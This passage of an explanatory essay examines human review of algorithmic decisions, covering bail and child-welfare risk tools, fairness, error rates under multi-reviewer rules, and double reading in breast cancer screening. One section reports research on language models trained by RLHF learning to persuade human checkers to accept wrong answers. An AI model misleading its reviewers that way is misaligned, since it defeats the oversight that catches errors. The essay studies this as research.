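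Many of the departures involved young defendants. The tool gave them high scores because young people are more likely to reoffend, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. According to the 2019 version, introducing the tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and would have raised it by 15 if judges had always followed it. The tool assessed only the risk of reoffending. If the only aim is to prevent crime, the judges were wrong to override it, but many of the overrides were right if a 19-year-old also deserves less punishment than a 40-year-old for the same crime.

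### Screeners who caught wrong scores

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did much better than most of the bail judges. They take calls about suspected abuse or neglect and decide which families to investigate. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has used county records to give them a score from 1 to 20 for the estimated risk that the authorities will later remove a child from the home or receive another report. For the highest-risk cases, a worker needs a supervisor's approval *not* to investigate.

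A technical fault sometimes made the tool misread its inputs, often as zero, and display the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault to study how workers responded to scores that were too high or too low.

Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and around 30 percent of the rest. Investigators later opened a case for more than half of the underestimated families they visited, compared with 15 percent of the others, so the workers seem to have spotted real problems. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high. For one group of families, workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. They investigated 66 percent of that group overall, and still investigated 57 percent of the families the tool had put there by mistake.

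The workers didn't need to know that the tool was broken, because they had the call itself and could look up the county's records, which were still correct. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well, and there is some reason for concern. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), also about a child abuse hotline, reports that less experienced workers followed the scores more closely than senior workers who had made these decisions without a tool.

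*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar tool in another US county. Children's hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21 percent when workers could consult the tool, though the overall share of families they investigated stayed the same. The workers didn't simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that having the score meant they didn't need to search through a family's history and could concentrate on what had changed.

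For legal and practical reasons, the trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone. Grimon and Mills instead estimated statistically how the tool would have done by itself, and concluded that workers who had the tool probably did better. But teams of about five people made the decisions, so the trial cannot show what a single reviewer would achieve.

### What separates good overrides from bad ones

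The best bail judges stood out for how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on the information it used. The two groups of judges also had similar demographics and years of experience, although fewer of the best judges had worked in law enforcement.

All the judges received a report with details that didn't affect the score, such as the defendant's address and any warnings from court staff. The less accurate judges gave too much weight to details that predict little, such as an out-of-state address, and too little to the warnings, which do predict misconduct. They also overreacted to recent events. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases. In a survey,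 the less accurate judges rated demographic factors such as race as more important than the best judges did, and mental health, drug use and ability to pay as less important.

Extra information helps only if it is relevant and the reviewer weighs it correctly. A loan officer who overrides a refusal after seeing a receipt for a repaid debt resembles the screeners who looked up the correct records. If the officer overrides it because the applicant seemed trustworthy, the officer probably more closely resembles the typical bail judge.

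This advantage may shrink as AI systems read more of the file. The Allegheny tool used database fields and had no information about what the caller had said. If a language model reads a transcript of the call and all the case notes, the reviewer has fewer facts that the model lacks. The reviewer could still phone the family's doctor or ask the applicant for a document that nobody had requested, but many organisations don't give reviewers time for that.

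### Does a reviewer make decisions fairer?

The Allegheny workers also appear to have prevented a wider racial gap. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the workers' decisions with what would have happened if the county had automatically investigated every child the tool rated as high risk. After the county supplied better data, an *Extended Analysis* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) corrected the figures.

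| Share of children investigated | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Workers told the researchers that they looked at each report as a whole and made allowances for the tool's limitations. In the table, the gap was almost as large before the tool was introduced, so the workers seem mostly to have kept the tool from widening it. Rittenhouse and colleagues (2026) are more positive about the same tool. They find that its introduction reduced racial disparities both in screening decisions and in how often the authorities removed children from their homes.

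A smaller gap isn't necessarily fairer, because equal rates would leave some children unprotected if one group really is in more danger. It's also unclear from the corrected data whether the workers were more accurate. The tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the workers in the first analysis, but 2 points less accurate in the second. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion from the comparison.

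Elsewhere, human discretion has made racial gaps worse. In the Virginia courts where judges responded most to the risk scores, the gap between Black and white defendants' sentences grew, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges treated high-scoring white defendants more leniently than Black defendants with the same scores.

Ben Green and Yiling Chen found something similar in *Disparate Interactions*, a 2019 experiment in which online workers predicted how defendants would behave before trial. Participants who saw an algorithm's risk score still predicted less accurately than the algorithm, and couldn't tell how accurate they or the algorithm were. The score also pushed their estimates up more for Black defendants and down more for white ones. The participants were laypeople who could earn a small bonus for accurate predictions, whereas the Virginia judges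 were sentencing real people.

In a European Commission experiment, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with an AI's recommendations. The AI was either one designed to be fair or a generic one that discriminated. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found that participants were equally likely to follow either AI, so their oversight didn't prevent the generic AI's discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias in the final decisions but not bias by nationality.

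The Commission's accounts of the experiment differ in emphasis. In an early summary (2024), its EU Policy Lab said that participants largely ignored the AI's advice. The Lab's later *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) warns that human oversight may even perpetuate discrimination, and adds that professionals often put their company's interests ahead of fairness. It recommends setting clearer guidelines on when to override the AI and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

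Discrimination is also hard to see in a single file. If the bank's system marks women down slightly, each refusal will look ordinary. An analyst who compares the results for a thousand men and a thousand women with similar finances can find the pattern, but an officer who reviews one of those applications usually can't. Reviewers can more easily notice unfairness that shows up in one person's circumstances, such as when a system treats a year of maternity leave as unemployment.

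### When the AI writes a convincing answer

A risk score is only a number, but a language model can give a reviewer a fluent argument for a wrong answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) may encourage this, because it trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, and people may give high ratings to answers that merely look right.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people 3 to 10 minutes to check a model's answers to questions about long texts, or its solutions to programming problems. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made the model better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people approved rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 points for the programs.

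Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code and attributed much of those increases to bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy for the model to exploit. When they fixed the bugs in one of the experiments, they no longer found support for the original claim, so it is unclear how much ordinary RLHF increases misses.

Reviewers can struggle even with a model that wasn't trained to persuade them. In *Confirmation bias*, participants knew that an AI was right most of the time but not always. After researching its answers online, they became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. *Confirmation bias* also re-examines earlier experiments that had more encouraging results, and concludes that people probably did well in them because they knew things the model didn't. The Allegheny screeners had the same advantage, which is likely to shrink as models improve.

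### Green's case against relying on human review

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement.

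Green argues that all three approaches depend on people spotting an algorithm's mistakes, which they mostly can't do. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. Letting staff override the algorithm doesn't help if most overrides make decisions worse, and explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more.

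Green also argues that officials who don't trust a tool to decide alone should improve it or stop using it, but that requiring a human reviewer lets them keep it and reassure the public. The agency can then take credit for the algorithm when things go well and blame the reviewer when they don't. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false face recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had also admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

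Green would make an agency justify an algorithm before using it. The agency would have to show in writing that an algorithm suits the decision. Some uses would be banned, and the more a decision calls for individual judgement, the weaker the case for an algorithm. If the agency planned to rely on human review, it would also need evidence that the review works, from experiments first with laypeople and then with the staff who would do the reviewing. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan, as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve surveillance technology before city departments use it. Once the algorithm was in use, the agency would keep monitoring how staff responded to it, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

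### What can be said for human review

One reply is that Green's first claim is too sweeping. Green cites the Allegheny study but treats it as an exception, and the child-protection trial has since added stronger evidence that trained staff can use a tool without deferring to it. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' privacy regulator, calls many common assumptions about human oversight overly optimistic but suggests practical ways to make it work (EDPS, 2025). Green could accept all of this, since the proposal allows human review as long as agencies don't just assume that it works. The child-protection trial is close to the kind of evidence that Green wants agencies to collect.

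Another reply is that some faults appear only after an agency starts using a tool. The Allegheny tool's fault did, so no assessment of the design beforehand would have caught it. Monitoring might have caught it, but only after some time, and meanwhile the screeners were deciding which children to visit. An agency that approves its tools carefully still needs someone who can act when one of them goes wrong.

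Human review is also easier to defend for appeals than for routine checks. A routine reviewer has to find a few mistakes among many correct outputs, often with no more information than the AI had. In an appeal, the applicant identifies the decision and explains what is wrong with it. The woman whom the bank refused can send in the receipt for the repaid debt, which gives the reviewer the kind of new, relevant information that led to good overrides in the field studies.

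Green objects that appeals put the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom won't know they can appeal or won't have the means to. Appeals also correct errors in only one direction, because nobody who wrongly receives a loan will appeal. These are good reasons not to rely on appeals alone, but they don't make appeals less useful to the people who bring them.

A human reviewer may also be worth having for reasons other than accuracy. Reuben Binns argues that treating people justly as individuals sometimes takes human judgement, because no set of rules can anticipate every circumstance that matters. On this view, the Virginia judges who spared young defendants were doing a part of their job that the tool could not. A named official can also explain a decision to the person it affects and answer for it to a court.

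Green would reply that this easily turns into scapegoating, and in Detroit it arguably did. A reviewer should be held responsible only for what they could have changed. A loan officer who has the file, enough time to read it and the authority to override the system can reasonably be held responsible for missing the receipt. The managers who chose the system, set the 10 percent limit and decided how many files each officer handles should be held responsible for those choices.

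## When should several reviewers make fewer errors than one?

A bank might add a second reviewer to reduce wrong decisions. It then needs a rule for when the two disagree, and under some rules the second reviewer introduces more errors than they remove. The benefit also depends on how often both reviewers miss the same errors.

### One example, three rules

Suppose the bank's AI makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 500 wrong. Each reviewer catches 60 percent of the AI's errors and overrides 2 percent of its correct decisions.

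One reviewer catches 300 of the 500 errors and misses 200. The reviewer also overrides 190 of the 9,500 correct decisions, so the bank ends up with 390 wrong decisions.

Now the bank adds a second reviewer with the same rates, who doesn't see the first one's decisions. If we assume for now that the two are fully independent, the chance that both make a mistake is the product of their separate chances.

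If either reviewer can override the AI, an error survives only when both miss it. This happens with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, which leaves 80 of the 500 errors. But two reviewers are also more likely than one to change a correct decision. Both leave a correct decision alone with probability 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604, so the bank wrongly changes the other 3.96 percent, or about 376 decisions. The total is 456 errors, more than with one reviewer.

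If both reviewers must agree before the bank overrides the AI, they correct an error only when both catch it. The probability of that is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the bank corrects 180 of the 500 errors and misses 320. The probability that both reviewers wrongly object to the same correct decision is only 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, so the bank wrongly overrides about 4 of the 9,500 correct decisions. This leaves about 324 errors in total.

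The bank could also ask a third reviewer, with the same rates, to settle disagreements. The first two both catch 36 percent of the errors and disagree about another 48 percent (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). The third catches 60 percent of the disputed errors, or 28.8 percent of all errors, so the three reviewers catch 64.8 percent and miss 176 errors. Among the correct decisions, the first two both object to 0.04 percent and disagree about 3.92 percent (2 × 0.02 × 0.98). The third objects to 2 percent of the disputed ones, which adds about 0.08 percent. That makes about 11 wrongful overrides, for a total of 187 missed errors and wrongful overrides.

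| Who reviews | Misses | Wrongful overrides | Wrong decisions | Reviews needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 500 | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| One reviewer | 200 | 190 | 390 | 10,000 |
| Two, either may override | 80 | 376 | 456 | 19,510 |
| Two, both must agree | 320 | 4 | 324 | 10,490 |
| Two, and a third settles disagreements | 176 | 11 | 187 | 20,612 |

The "either" rule has the fewest misses and the most wrongful overrides. It makes the most total errors of the reviewed options because correct decisions outnumber errors by 19 to 1, so even a small rise in the rate of wrongful overrides adds many errors. In this example, it is still better than a single reviewer if a miss does at least 1.6 times as much harm as a wrongful override, and better than the third-reviewer rule if a miss does about four times as much. The EU AI Act's two-person check for face matches is an "either" rule, because one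 objection is enough to reject the match.

### What the second reviewer has to look at

The "both" rule needs few extra reviews because the second reviewer can skip every case the first one accepted, where the AI's decision will stand regardless. The first reviewer overrides 490 of the AI's decisions, of which 300 were wrong and 190 were right. The second reviewer looks only at these, and confirms 180 of the good overrides and about 4 of the bad ones. The bank avoids 66 wrong decisions with 490 extra reviews, or about seven reviews for each wrong decision avoided. The third-reviewer rule avoids 203 but needs 10,612 extra reviews, or about 52 for each.

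However, the second reviewer probably wouldn't keep the same rates on these cases. The AI was wrong in 61 percent of them, compared with 5 percent of all cases, and the reviewer knows that a colleague objected to each one. Both facts make it easier to agree with the override. The bank could hide the first decision by mixing in cases that the first reviewer accepted, but this would require more reviews.

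The "either" rule has the opposite problem because the second reviewer sees few errors, and rare errors are easier to miss. That reviewer needs to check only the 9,510 cases that the first one accepted, and only 200 of those, about 2 percent, contain an error. *The two inspector problem*, a modelling study of factory inspection, describes a similar "fault rate effect", in which inspectors detect fewer defects with each reinspection.

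The choice of rule matters even more when the AI is very accurate. Suppose it gets 100 of the 10,000 decisions wrong and the reviewers' rates stay the same. One reviewer raises the number of wrong decisions to 238, and two reviewers who can each override the AI raise it to 408. Requiring both reviewers to agree on an override lowers it to 68, and adding a third to settle disagreements lowers it to 47. So a bank whose single reviewer adds more errors than they correct might solve the problem by requiring a second person to approve each override.

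The same pattern appears with larger groups. *Characteristic Curves for Multiple-Inspector Sampling Plans with Inspection Errors* (Maisano, Ferrara and Franceschini, 2025) shows how the errors of several independent inspectors combine. In one example, five fictitious inspectors check luxury garments. When all five know the products well, the least accurate inspector wrongly rejects 6 percent of good garments. The paper's formula implies that the group will reject about 18 percent of good garments if one objection is enough, but fewer than 1 in 2,000 if a majority has to object.

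Reviewers can partly make up for a bad rule by changing how readily they object. *The two inspector problem* gave each simulated inspector the rewards and penalties that produced the best results, then compared ways of combining two inspectors. The choice of method changed performance by only 5 to 10 percent. A bank with an "either" rule could therefore tell its reviewers to override only when fairly sure, and one with a "both" rule could encourage its reviewers to object more freely.

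### When reviewers miss the same errors

All of these figures assume that reviewers err independently, which real reviewers rarely do. Statistical Engineering's *Repeated Inspections* warns against a common mistake in calculating the benefit of a second inspection. If one inspection misses 10 percent of flaws, people square the 10 percent and conclude that two inspections will miss only 1 percent, even though the second may well miss the same flaws as the first.

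A correlation, *r*, measures how far the misses coincide. It is 0 if one reviewer's misses tell us nothing about the other's, and 1 if both always miss the same errors. Let *q* be the share of AI errors that each reviewer misses. Score each reviewer 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. Each score then has an average of *q* and a variance of *q*(1 − *q*). The covariance of the two scores is the probability that both reviewers miss, minus *q*². Since *r* is the covariance divided by the variance, it follows that:

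P(both miss) = *q*² + *r* · *q*(1 − *q*)

The first term is the probability if the reviewers' mistakes are independent, and the second is the increase from making the same mistakes. In the bank's example, *q* is 0.4, so the probability is 0.16 + 0.24*r*. Under the "either" rule, the number of undetected errors rises from 80 when *r* is 0 to 140 when *r* is 0.5 and 200 when *r* is 1, which is as many as one reviewer would miss alone. For the flaw inspections, a correlation of 0.5 would make two inspections together miss 5.5 percent of flaws instead of 1 percent.

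Wrongful overrides can be correlated too. The next table applies the same *r* to both kinds of error.

| Correlation | "Either" rule: misses + wrongful overrides | "Both" rule: misses + wrongful overrides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 + 376 = 456 | 320 + 4 = 324 |
| 0.5 | 140 + 283 = 423 | 260 + 97 = 357 |
| 1 | 200 + 190 = 390 | 200 + 190 = 390 |

As the correlation rises, both rules move towards the result for one reviewer. Under the "either" rule, total errors fall, but a bank that chose the rule to catch more errors gradually loses that benefit. Under the "both" rule, the second reviewer prevents fewer wrongful overrides. Under the third-reviewer rule, total errors rise from 187 to about 289 if all three reviewers always reach the same answer on a random half of the cases and decide independently on the rest.

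### Why reviewers' errors overlap

Two reviewers' misses can be correlated even if the reviewers never speak to each other, because some errors are harder to spot than others. Suppose half of the AI's 500 errors are easy, such as a misplaced decimal point, and each reviewer misses 10 percent of them. The other half are hard, and each reviewer misses 70 percent. Each reviewer still misses 40 percent overall. If their misses are independent within each half, both reviewers miss 1 percent of the easy errors and 49 percent of the hard ones, or 25 percent overall. The "either" rule then leaves 125 errors undetected, compared with 80 if the misses were independent across all 500 errors. This is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.38 between the reviewers' misses.

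In practice, some errors are harder to catch than others. In Beck and colleagues' experiment with emissions reports, people caught most of the simple slips but missed most of the errors that required knowledge of the accounting rules to spot.

Blinded review can't remove this kind of overlap. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing each other, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that their votes can still be correlated through common causes, such as shared evidence, ways of thinking, or conditions like a hot or noisy room. Reviewers of AI decisions share at least three important causes.

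Two loan officers reviewing the same AI decision see the same output, so a wrong risk score or a persuasive explanation pulls both towards the same mistake. Even if each is reasonably careful, they are likely to accept the AI's errors in the same cases.

Reviewers can also make the same error because they read the same file. If the receipt for the repaid debt never reached the bank, neither officer can find it. *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2002) gives the example of an innocent person whose hair the wind has blown to a crime scene. Jurors who see only that evidence may all convict, however many of them there are. Dietrich and List prove that as a jury grows, the chance that its majority is right approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading. In the bank's case, if the file points to the wrong answer in 50 of the 500 errors,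 having more people read it won't reliably correct those 50. To correct them, someone has to phone the applicant or ask for another document.

Officers who attended the same training course may also misunderstand a rule in the same way. If the course taught them to count a one-off redundancy payment as salary, they will accept an AI decision that does so. Bang and Frith (2017), in *Making better decisions in groups*, point out that asking people with similar backgrounds to work separately doesn't solve this, because they will still interpret new information in similar ways.

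An experiment with AI models shows how much errors can overlap. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) used eight set-ups of OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort about 1,200 questions to the UK Prime Minister into 21 topics. Each set-up disagreed with the human coders on roughly 30 percent of the questions. If those disagreements had been independent, all eight set-ups would almost never have differed from the coders on the same question. But on 191 questions, all eight chose the same topic as each other and a different one from the coders. The coders may have been wrong about some of these, but it would still be a mistake to count the eight answers as eight separate opinions. Human reviewers should differ more than copies of one model do, but their errors may still be correlated.

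The bank could make its reviewers' errors less correlated by choosing a second reviewer from another department, or by having that person decide before seeing the score or check the applicant's own account of their finances. Such changes could reduce errors more than adding a third officer with the same file and training.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet published the classic argument for larger groups, his jury theorem, in 1785. It applies to questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. If the voters are independent and each has the same probability of being right, and that probability is greater than one half, then the chance of a correct majority rises as the (odd) number of voters grows, and approaches certainty.

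If each of three voters has a chance *p* of being right, the chance that the majority is right is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. When *p* is 60 percent, this is 64.8 percent. The bank catches the same share of errors with a third reviewer, because having a third person settle disagreements amounts to a majority vote. A majority of five voters would be right 68 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 percent.

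If *p* is less than one half, the theorem implies that adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. This matters for review because people who do well overall can still be wrong most of the time on one class of cases. Beck's participants caught 31 percent of the errors that depended on accounting rules. The formula implies that groups of three deciding by majority would have caught only about 23 percent. On the case that 79 percent of participants wrongly rejected, the groups would have been wrong about 89 percent of the time.

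In the bank's example with easy and hard errors, a majority vote of three reviewers catches 97 percent of the easy errors, up from 90 percent for a single reviewer, but only 22 percent of the hard ones, down from 30. On average, the three catch 59.4 percent of errors, slightly less than the single reviewer's 60 percent. Five reviewers would catch 58 percent, and a very large panel would catch half, because it would find every easy error and no hard ones. Adding reviewers would still reduce wrongful overrides if reviewers made those mistakes independently, but it would not reduce misses.

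The "either" rule doesn't have this weakness. Two reviewers who each catch 30 percent of the hard errors together catch 51 percent, because only one of them has to notice the problem. A bank worried about hard errors could therefore send a case to a specialist, instead of a third ordinary reviewer, when only one reviewer objects. If the specialist catches 80 percent of hard errors, this arrangement catches 43 percent of them, about twice as many as with an ordinary third reviewer. The total is limited because the specialist never sees the errors that both of the first two reviewers missed.

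*Jury Theorems* describes a tension between Condorcet's two main conditions. Reviewers' errors look more independent within a narrow class of cases, because that removes the effect of some cases being harder than others. But in some of those classes, most reviewers will be wrong. Later versions of the theorem assume, roughly, that people face helpful circumstances more often than equally misleading ones. Larger groups are then still more accurate, but only up to a limit.

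### Talking it over, or asking the same person twice

Two reviewers who disagree may discuss the case and go with whoever is more confident. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) tested choosing the more confident person's answer without discussion. Volunteers judged which of two lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger, and rated their confidence. Koriat then paired the volunteers in the analysis and took the more confident person's answer each time.

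On questions that most people got right, this method was correct 85.9 percent of the time, compared with 82.5 percent for the better member of each pair. On questions that most people got wrong, it was correct 19.9 percent of the time, compared with 26.6 percent for the better member. People were more confident in the answer that most people chose, whether or not it was true. Koriat gives the example of two people deciding whether Australia's capital is Canberra or Sydney, where the more confident person is more likely to be wrong. Two officers who share a misunderstanding about what counts as income could have the same problem.

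A bank might also ask one officer to review each file twice. Koriat also tested repeat judgments, by giving people the same questions again a week later. The correlation was 0.63 between one person's two decisions and 0.02 between the decisions of two different people. If those figures applied to misses in the bank's example, two different reviewers would leave about 82 errors undetected under the "either" rule, and one reviewer checking twice would leave about 156. Koriat's participants were judging lines, which is very different from reading loan files, and colleagues with the same training would probably have a correlation well above 0.02. Still, adding a second reviewer should usually catch more errors than having the first reviewer check again.

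### Averaging removes noise but not shared bias

Some reviewers give an estimate instead of a yes or no. Suppose an applicant's true risk of default is 8 percent. The bank officers' estimates average 11 percent, so they have a bias of 3 points. The estimates vary around that average with a standard deviation of 4 points, which is the noise. The average squared error is the bias squared plus the noise squared, or 9 + 16 = 25, so a typical error is 5 points.

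Averaging the estimates of *n* independent officers divides the noise by the square root of *n* but does not change the bias. With four officers, the noise falls to 2 points and the typical error to 3.6. With twelve, the typical error is 3.2. Adding more officers can never bring it below 3, because the bias is 3 points.

*Noise*, which Sibony and Sunstein wrote with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, illustrates shared error with five shooters whose shots all land below and to the left of the bullseye. More shots from the same group would show more precisely where they tend to hit, but that spot would still be off the bullseye.

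Kahneman made the same point about insurance in an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019). He expected that having twelve underwriters assess the same risk would eliminate the noise and leave the bias, though twelve independent underwriters would reduce the noise by only about 70 percent. He also said that Google has at least four people assess each job candidate independently, which cuts the standard deviation of the error by at least half, the reduction the square-root rule predicts for the noise.

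Even noise doesn't average out completely if it is correlated. Bang and Frith simulated groups whose members' errors were correlated and found that the benefit of adding members levelled off. If the loan officers' errors had a correlation of 0.5, averaging could reduce the noise from 4 points to about 2.8 at best, however many officers there were.

Majority voting can make a shared bias worse. Suppose a bank's AI has wrongly refused good applicants from two districts. Each officer overturns 55 percent of these refusals in one district and 45 percent in the other. If three officers vote independently, they overturn about 57.5 percent in the first district and 42.5 percent in the second, so the gap grows from 10 percentage points to about 15. A bank that adds reviewers to make its decisions fairer should first check whether its officers share a bias.

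### Reviewers of unequal accuracy

Pooling decisions also works less well when one reviewer is much better than the others. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Diagnoses* describes research published in 2016 by Ralf Kurvers and colleagues, who combined more than 20,000 breast and skin cancer diagnoses from over 140 doctors by following either the majority or the most confident doctor. A group did better than its best member only if its members were similarly accurate, and did worse if their accuracy differed too much. This held for groups of different sizes.

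A three-person majority vote shows why. Suppose a bank's best reviewer gets 90 percent of disputed files right, and the three reviewers make errors independently. If the other two each get 60 percent right, the majority is right only 79 percent of the time, because the two weaker reviewers can outvote the strong one. If they each get 80 percent right, the majority reaches 93 percent. They each need at least 75 percent for the vote to match the best reviewer. At that level, each has 3 to 1 odds of being right, so when they agree, their combined judgment is as strong as the best reviewer's, at 9 to 1.

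A bank that doesn't know which of its reviewers is best can still benefit from combining their decisions. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs*, a study of spine images, found that groups generally beat the average individual but beat the best one only when their members were similar. The study recommends combining decisions when individual performance is unknown.

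If the bank knows which reviewers are better, it can give their opinions more weight. Bang and Frith warn that small groups tend not to do this on their own, because people treat each other as equally able, perhaps to avoid conflict. Letting the best reviewer settle disagreements between the other two produces the same decisions as a majority vote, which is right only 79 percent of the time if those two are each right 60 percent of the time. This saves the best reviewer's time, since the other two would disagree on only 48 percent of the files, but the bank would make fewer mistakes if the best reviewer decided every file.

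## Where has a second reviewer been shown to catch more errors?

In breast cancer screening, a second reader regularly finds cancers that the first missed. Two readers each look at a woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for more tests. Neither starts from an AI's answer. Biopsies and later diagnoses show which decisions were wrong.

### When either reader can recall a woman

Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 consecutive screening examinations in the south of the Netherlands. Thirteen radiologists read the mammograms, each of whom read at least 10,000 a year. The second reader didn't know the first reader's decision, and the programme recalled a woman if either reader wanted to.

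The first readers recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second readers recalled another 612, of whom 82 had cancer. The second readers raised the number of cancers found by 13 percent and the recall rate from 3.0 to 3.6 percent. They also added 530 false alarms, which raised the false-alarm rate from 23.4 to 28.7 per 1,000 examinations.

About 13 percent of the second reader's extra recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 21 percent of the first reader's recalls, so there were six or seven false alarms for each extra cancer found. Most of the women whom only the second reader recalled needed more imaging but no biopsy. Coolen and colleagues considered the extra false alarms acceptable given the additional cancers found.

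Reading is also cheap. The Dutch programme spent €66 on each examination in 2014, less than a tenth of it on radiologists. If both readers cost the same, the second reader's time cost at most about €4,000 for each extra cancer found, not counting the tests for the women recalled.

Even with two readers, another 162 women developed an "interval cancer", one diagnosed between two screening rounds. Of all the cancers found by the next round, the first reader had caught 71 percent and the two readers together 81 percent. An equally accurate second reader whose mistakes were fully independent of the first's would have raised the total to about 92 percent. Some of the interval cancers probably weren't visible on the mammogram, so no number of readers could have found them. The readers also shared a cue, because both could see whether the technician who took the images would have recalled the woman.

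### When someone settles the disagreements

English screening centres send disagreements between readers to arbitration. Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues analysed a year of routine data on 805,206 women at 33 centres in *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018). The table compares their results with the Dutch ones.

| | First reader alone | Either reader can recall | After arbitration |
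|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands: women recalled | 3.0% | 3.6% | not used |
| Netherlands: cancers found | 616 | 698 | not used |
| England: women recalled | 4.76% | 6.19% | 4.08% |
| England: cancers found | 6,428 | at least 7,055 | 7,055 |

In English centres, arbitrators dismissed about a third of the recalls that one or both readers had proposed. The centres recalled about 5,400 fewer women than the first readers would have recalled alone, and found 627 cancers that only the second reader had spotted. Under the Dutch rule, second readers would have increased recalls in England too.

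The Dutch programme used the "either" rule, so its second readers could only add recalls. Under the English rule, a second reader who sees nothing wrong can also send the first reader's recall to arbitration, where it may be dropped. Under the "both" rule, a second reader can only remove recalls. According to the Canadian Partnership Against Cancer's *Improving ACRs*, the most realistic option for Canada, given its limited resources, is a second reading only for women whom the first reader might recall.

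Arbitration works well partly because disagreement tells a centre where to look. Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, published the decisions of both readers for 401,682 English women, in cases where the second reader reported not having seen the first one's opinion. Their counts give the share of women in each group who had a cancer diagnosis by the end of the next screening round:

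| Readers' decisions | Women | Later had a cancer diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Both wanted a recall | 12,667 | 25.7% |
| Only one did | 14,262 | 4.8% |
| Neither did | 374,753 | 0.8% |

Arbitrators reviewed the cases of fewer than 4 percent of the women, and cancer was six times as common among these women as among those both readers cleared. A bank could similarly use disagreement between two loan officers to decide which files need an expensive third review.

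Arbitrators also make mistakes, and in Quinn's data they probably overruled some readers who were right. At least one reader wanted to recall 3,931 of the women who turned out to have cancer, but the centres found only 3,539 cancers at that screening, so at least 392 of these women were diagnosed later. Some of them had probably gone for tests that found nothing, or developed a new cancer afterwards, but that probably doesn't explain every case.

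This also inflates the English result. The 6,428 cancers in the first column exclude any that the first reader spotted but the arbitrators dismissed, although a reader working alone would have recalled those women. The true gain over a single reader is therefore smaller than 627 cancers, by an unknown amount.

Arbitration does not always bring recalls below a single reader's level. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) pooled older studies of double reading with arbitration or a consensus discussion. Two readers found 8 percent more cancers than one. They also recalled 8 percent more women, though that increase could have been due to chance. The guideline's expert panel noted that double reading helps more when the readers are not very experienced.

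Centres may also be able to choose better pairs of readers. English guidelines recommend pairing readers who recall many women with readers who recall few, to balance each other. *Modeling Radiologists' Assessments to Explore Pairing Strategies for Optimized Double Reading* (Gommers, Abbey and colleagues, 2024) tested this by simulation, using results from more than three million examinations in Sweden, England and Norway. Pairing readers this way did no better than pairing them at random. Pairing readers with similar false alarm rates cut the share of healthy English women whom at least one reader flagged from 5.76 to 5.51 percent, without a significant change in cancers found. Two readers who both raise many false alarms will more often raise them about the same women, which leaves fewer disagreements to settle.

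### Do the extra cancers matter?

The cancers that only the second reader finds tend to be less dangerous. In the Dutch study, 59 percent of the invasive ones were of the lowest grade, compared with 40 percent of those the first reader found. In England, 30.5 percent of the cancers that only the second reader found were ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells that haven't spread beyond the milk ducts), compared with 22.0 percent of the rest. The invasive ones were also smaller, averaging 14.2 millimetres, compared with 16.7.

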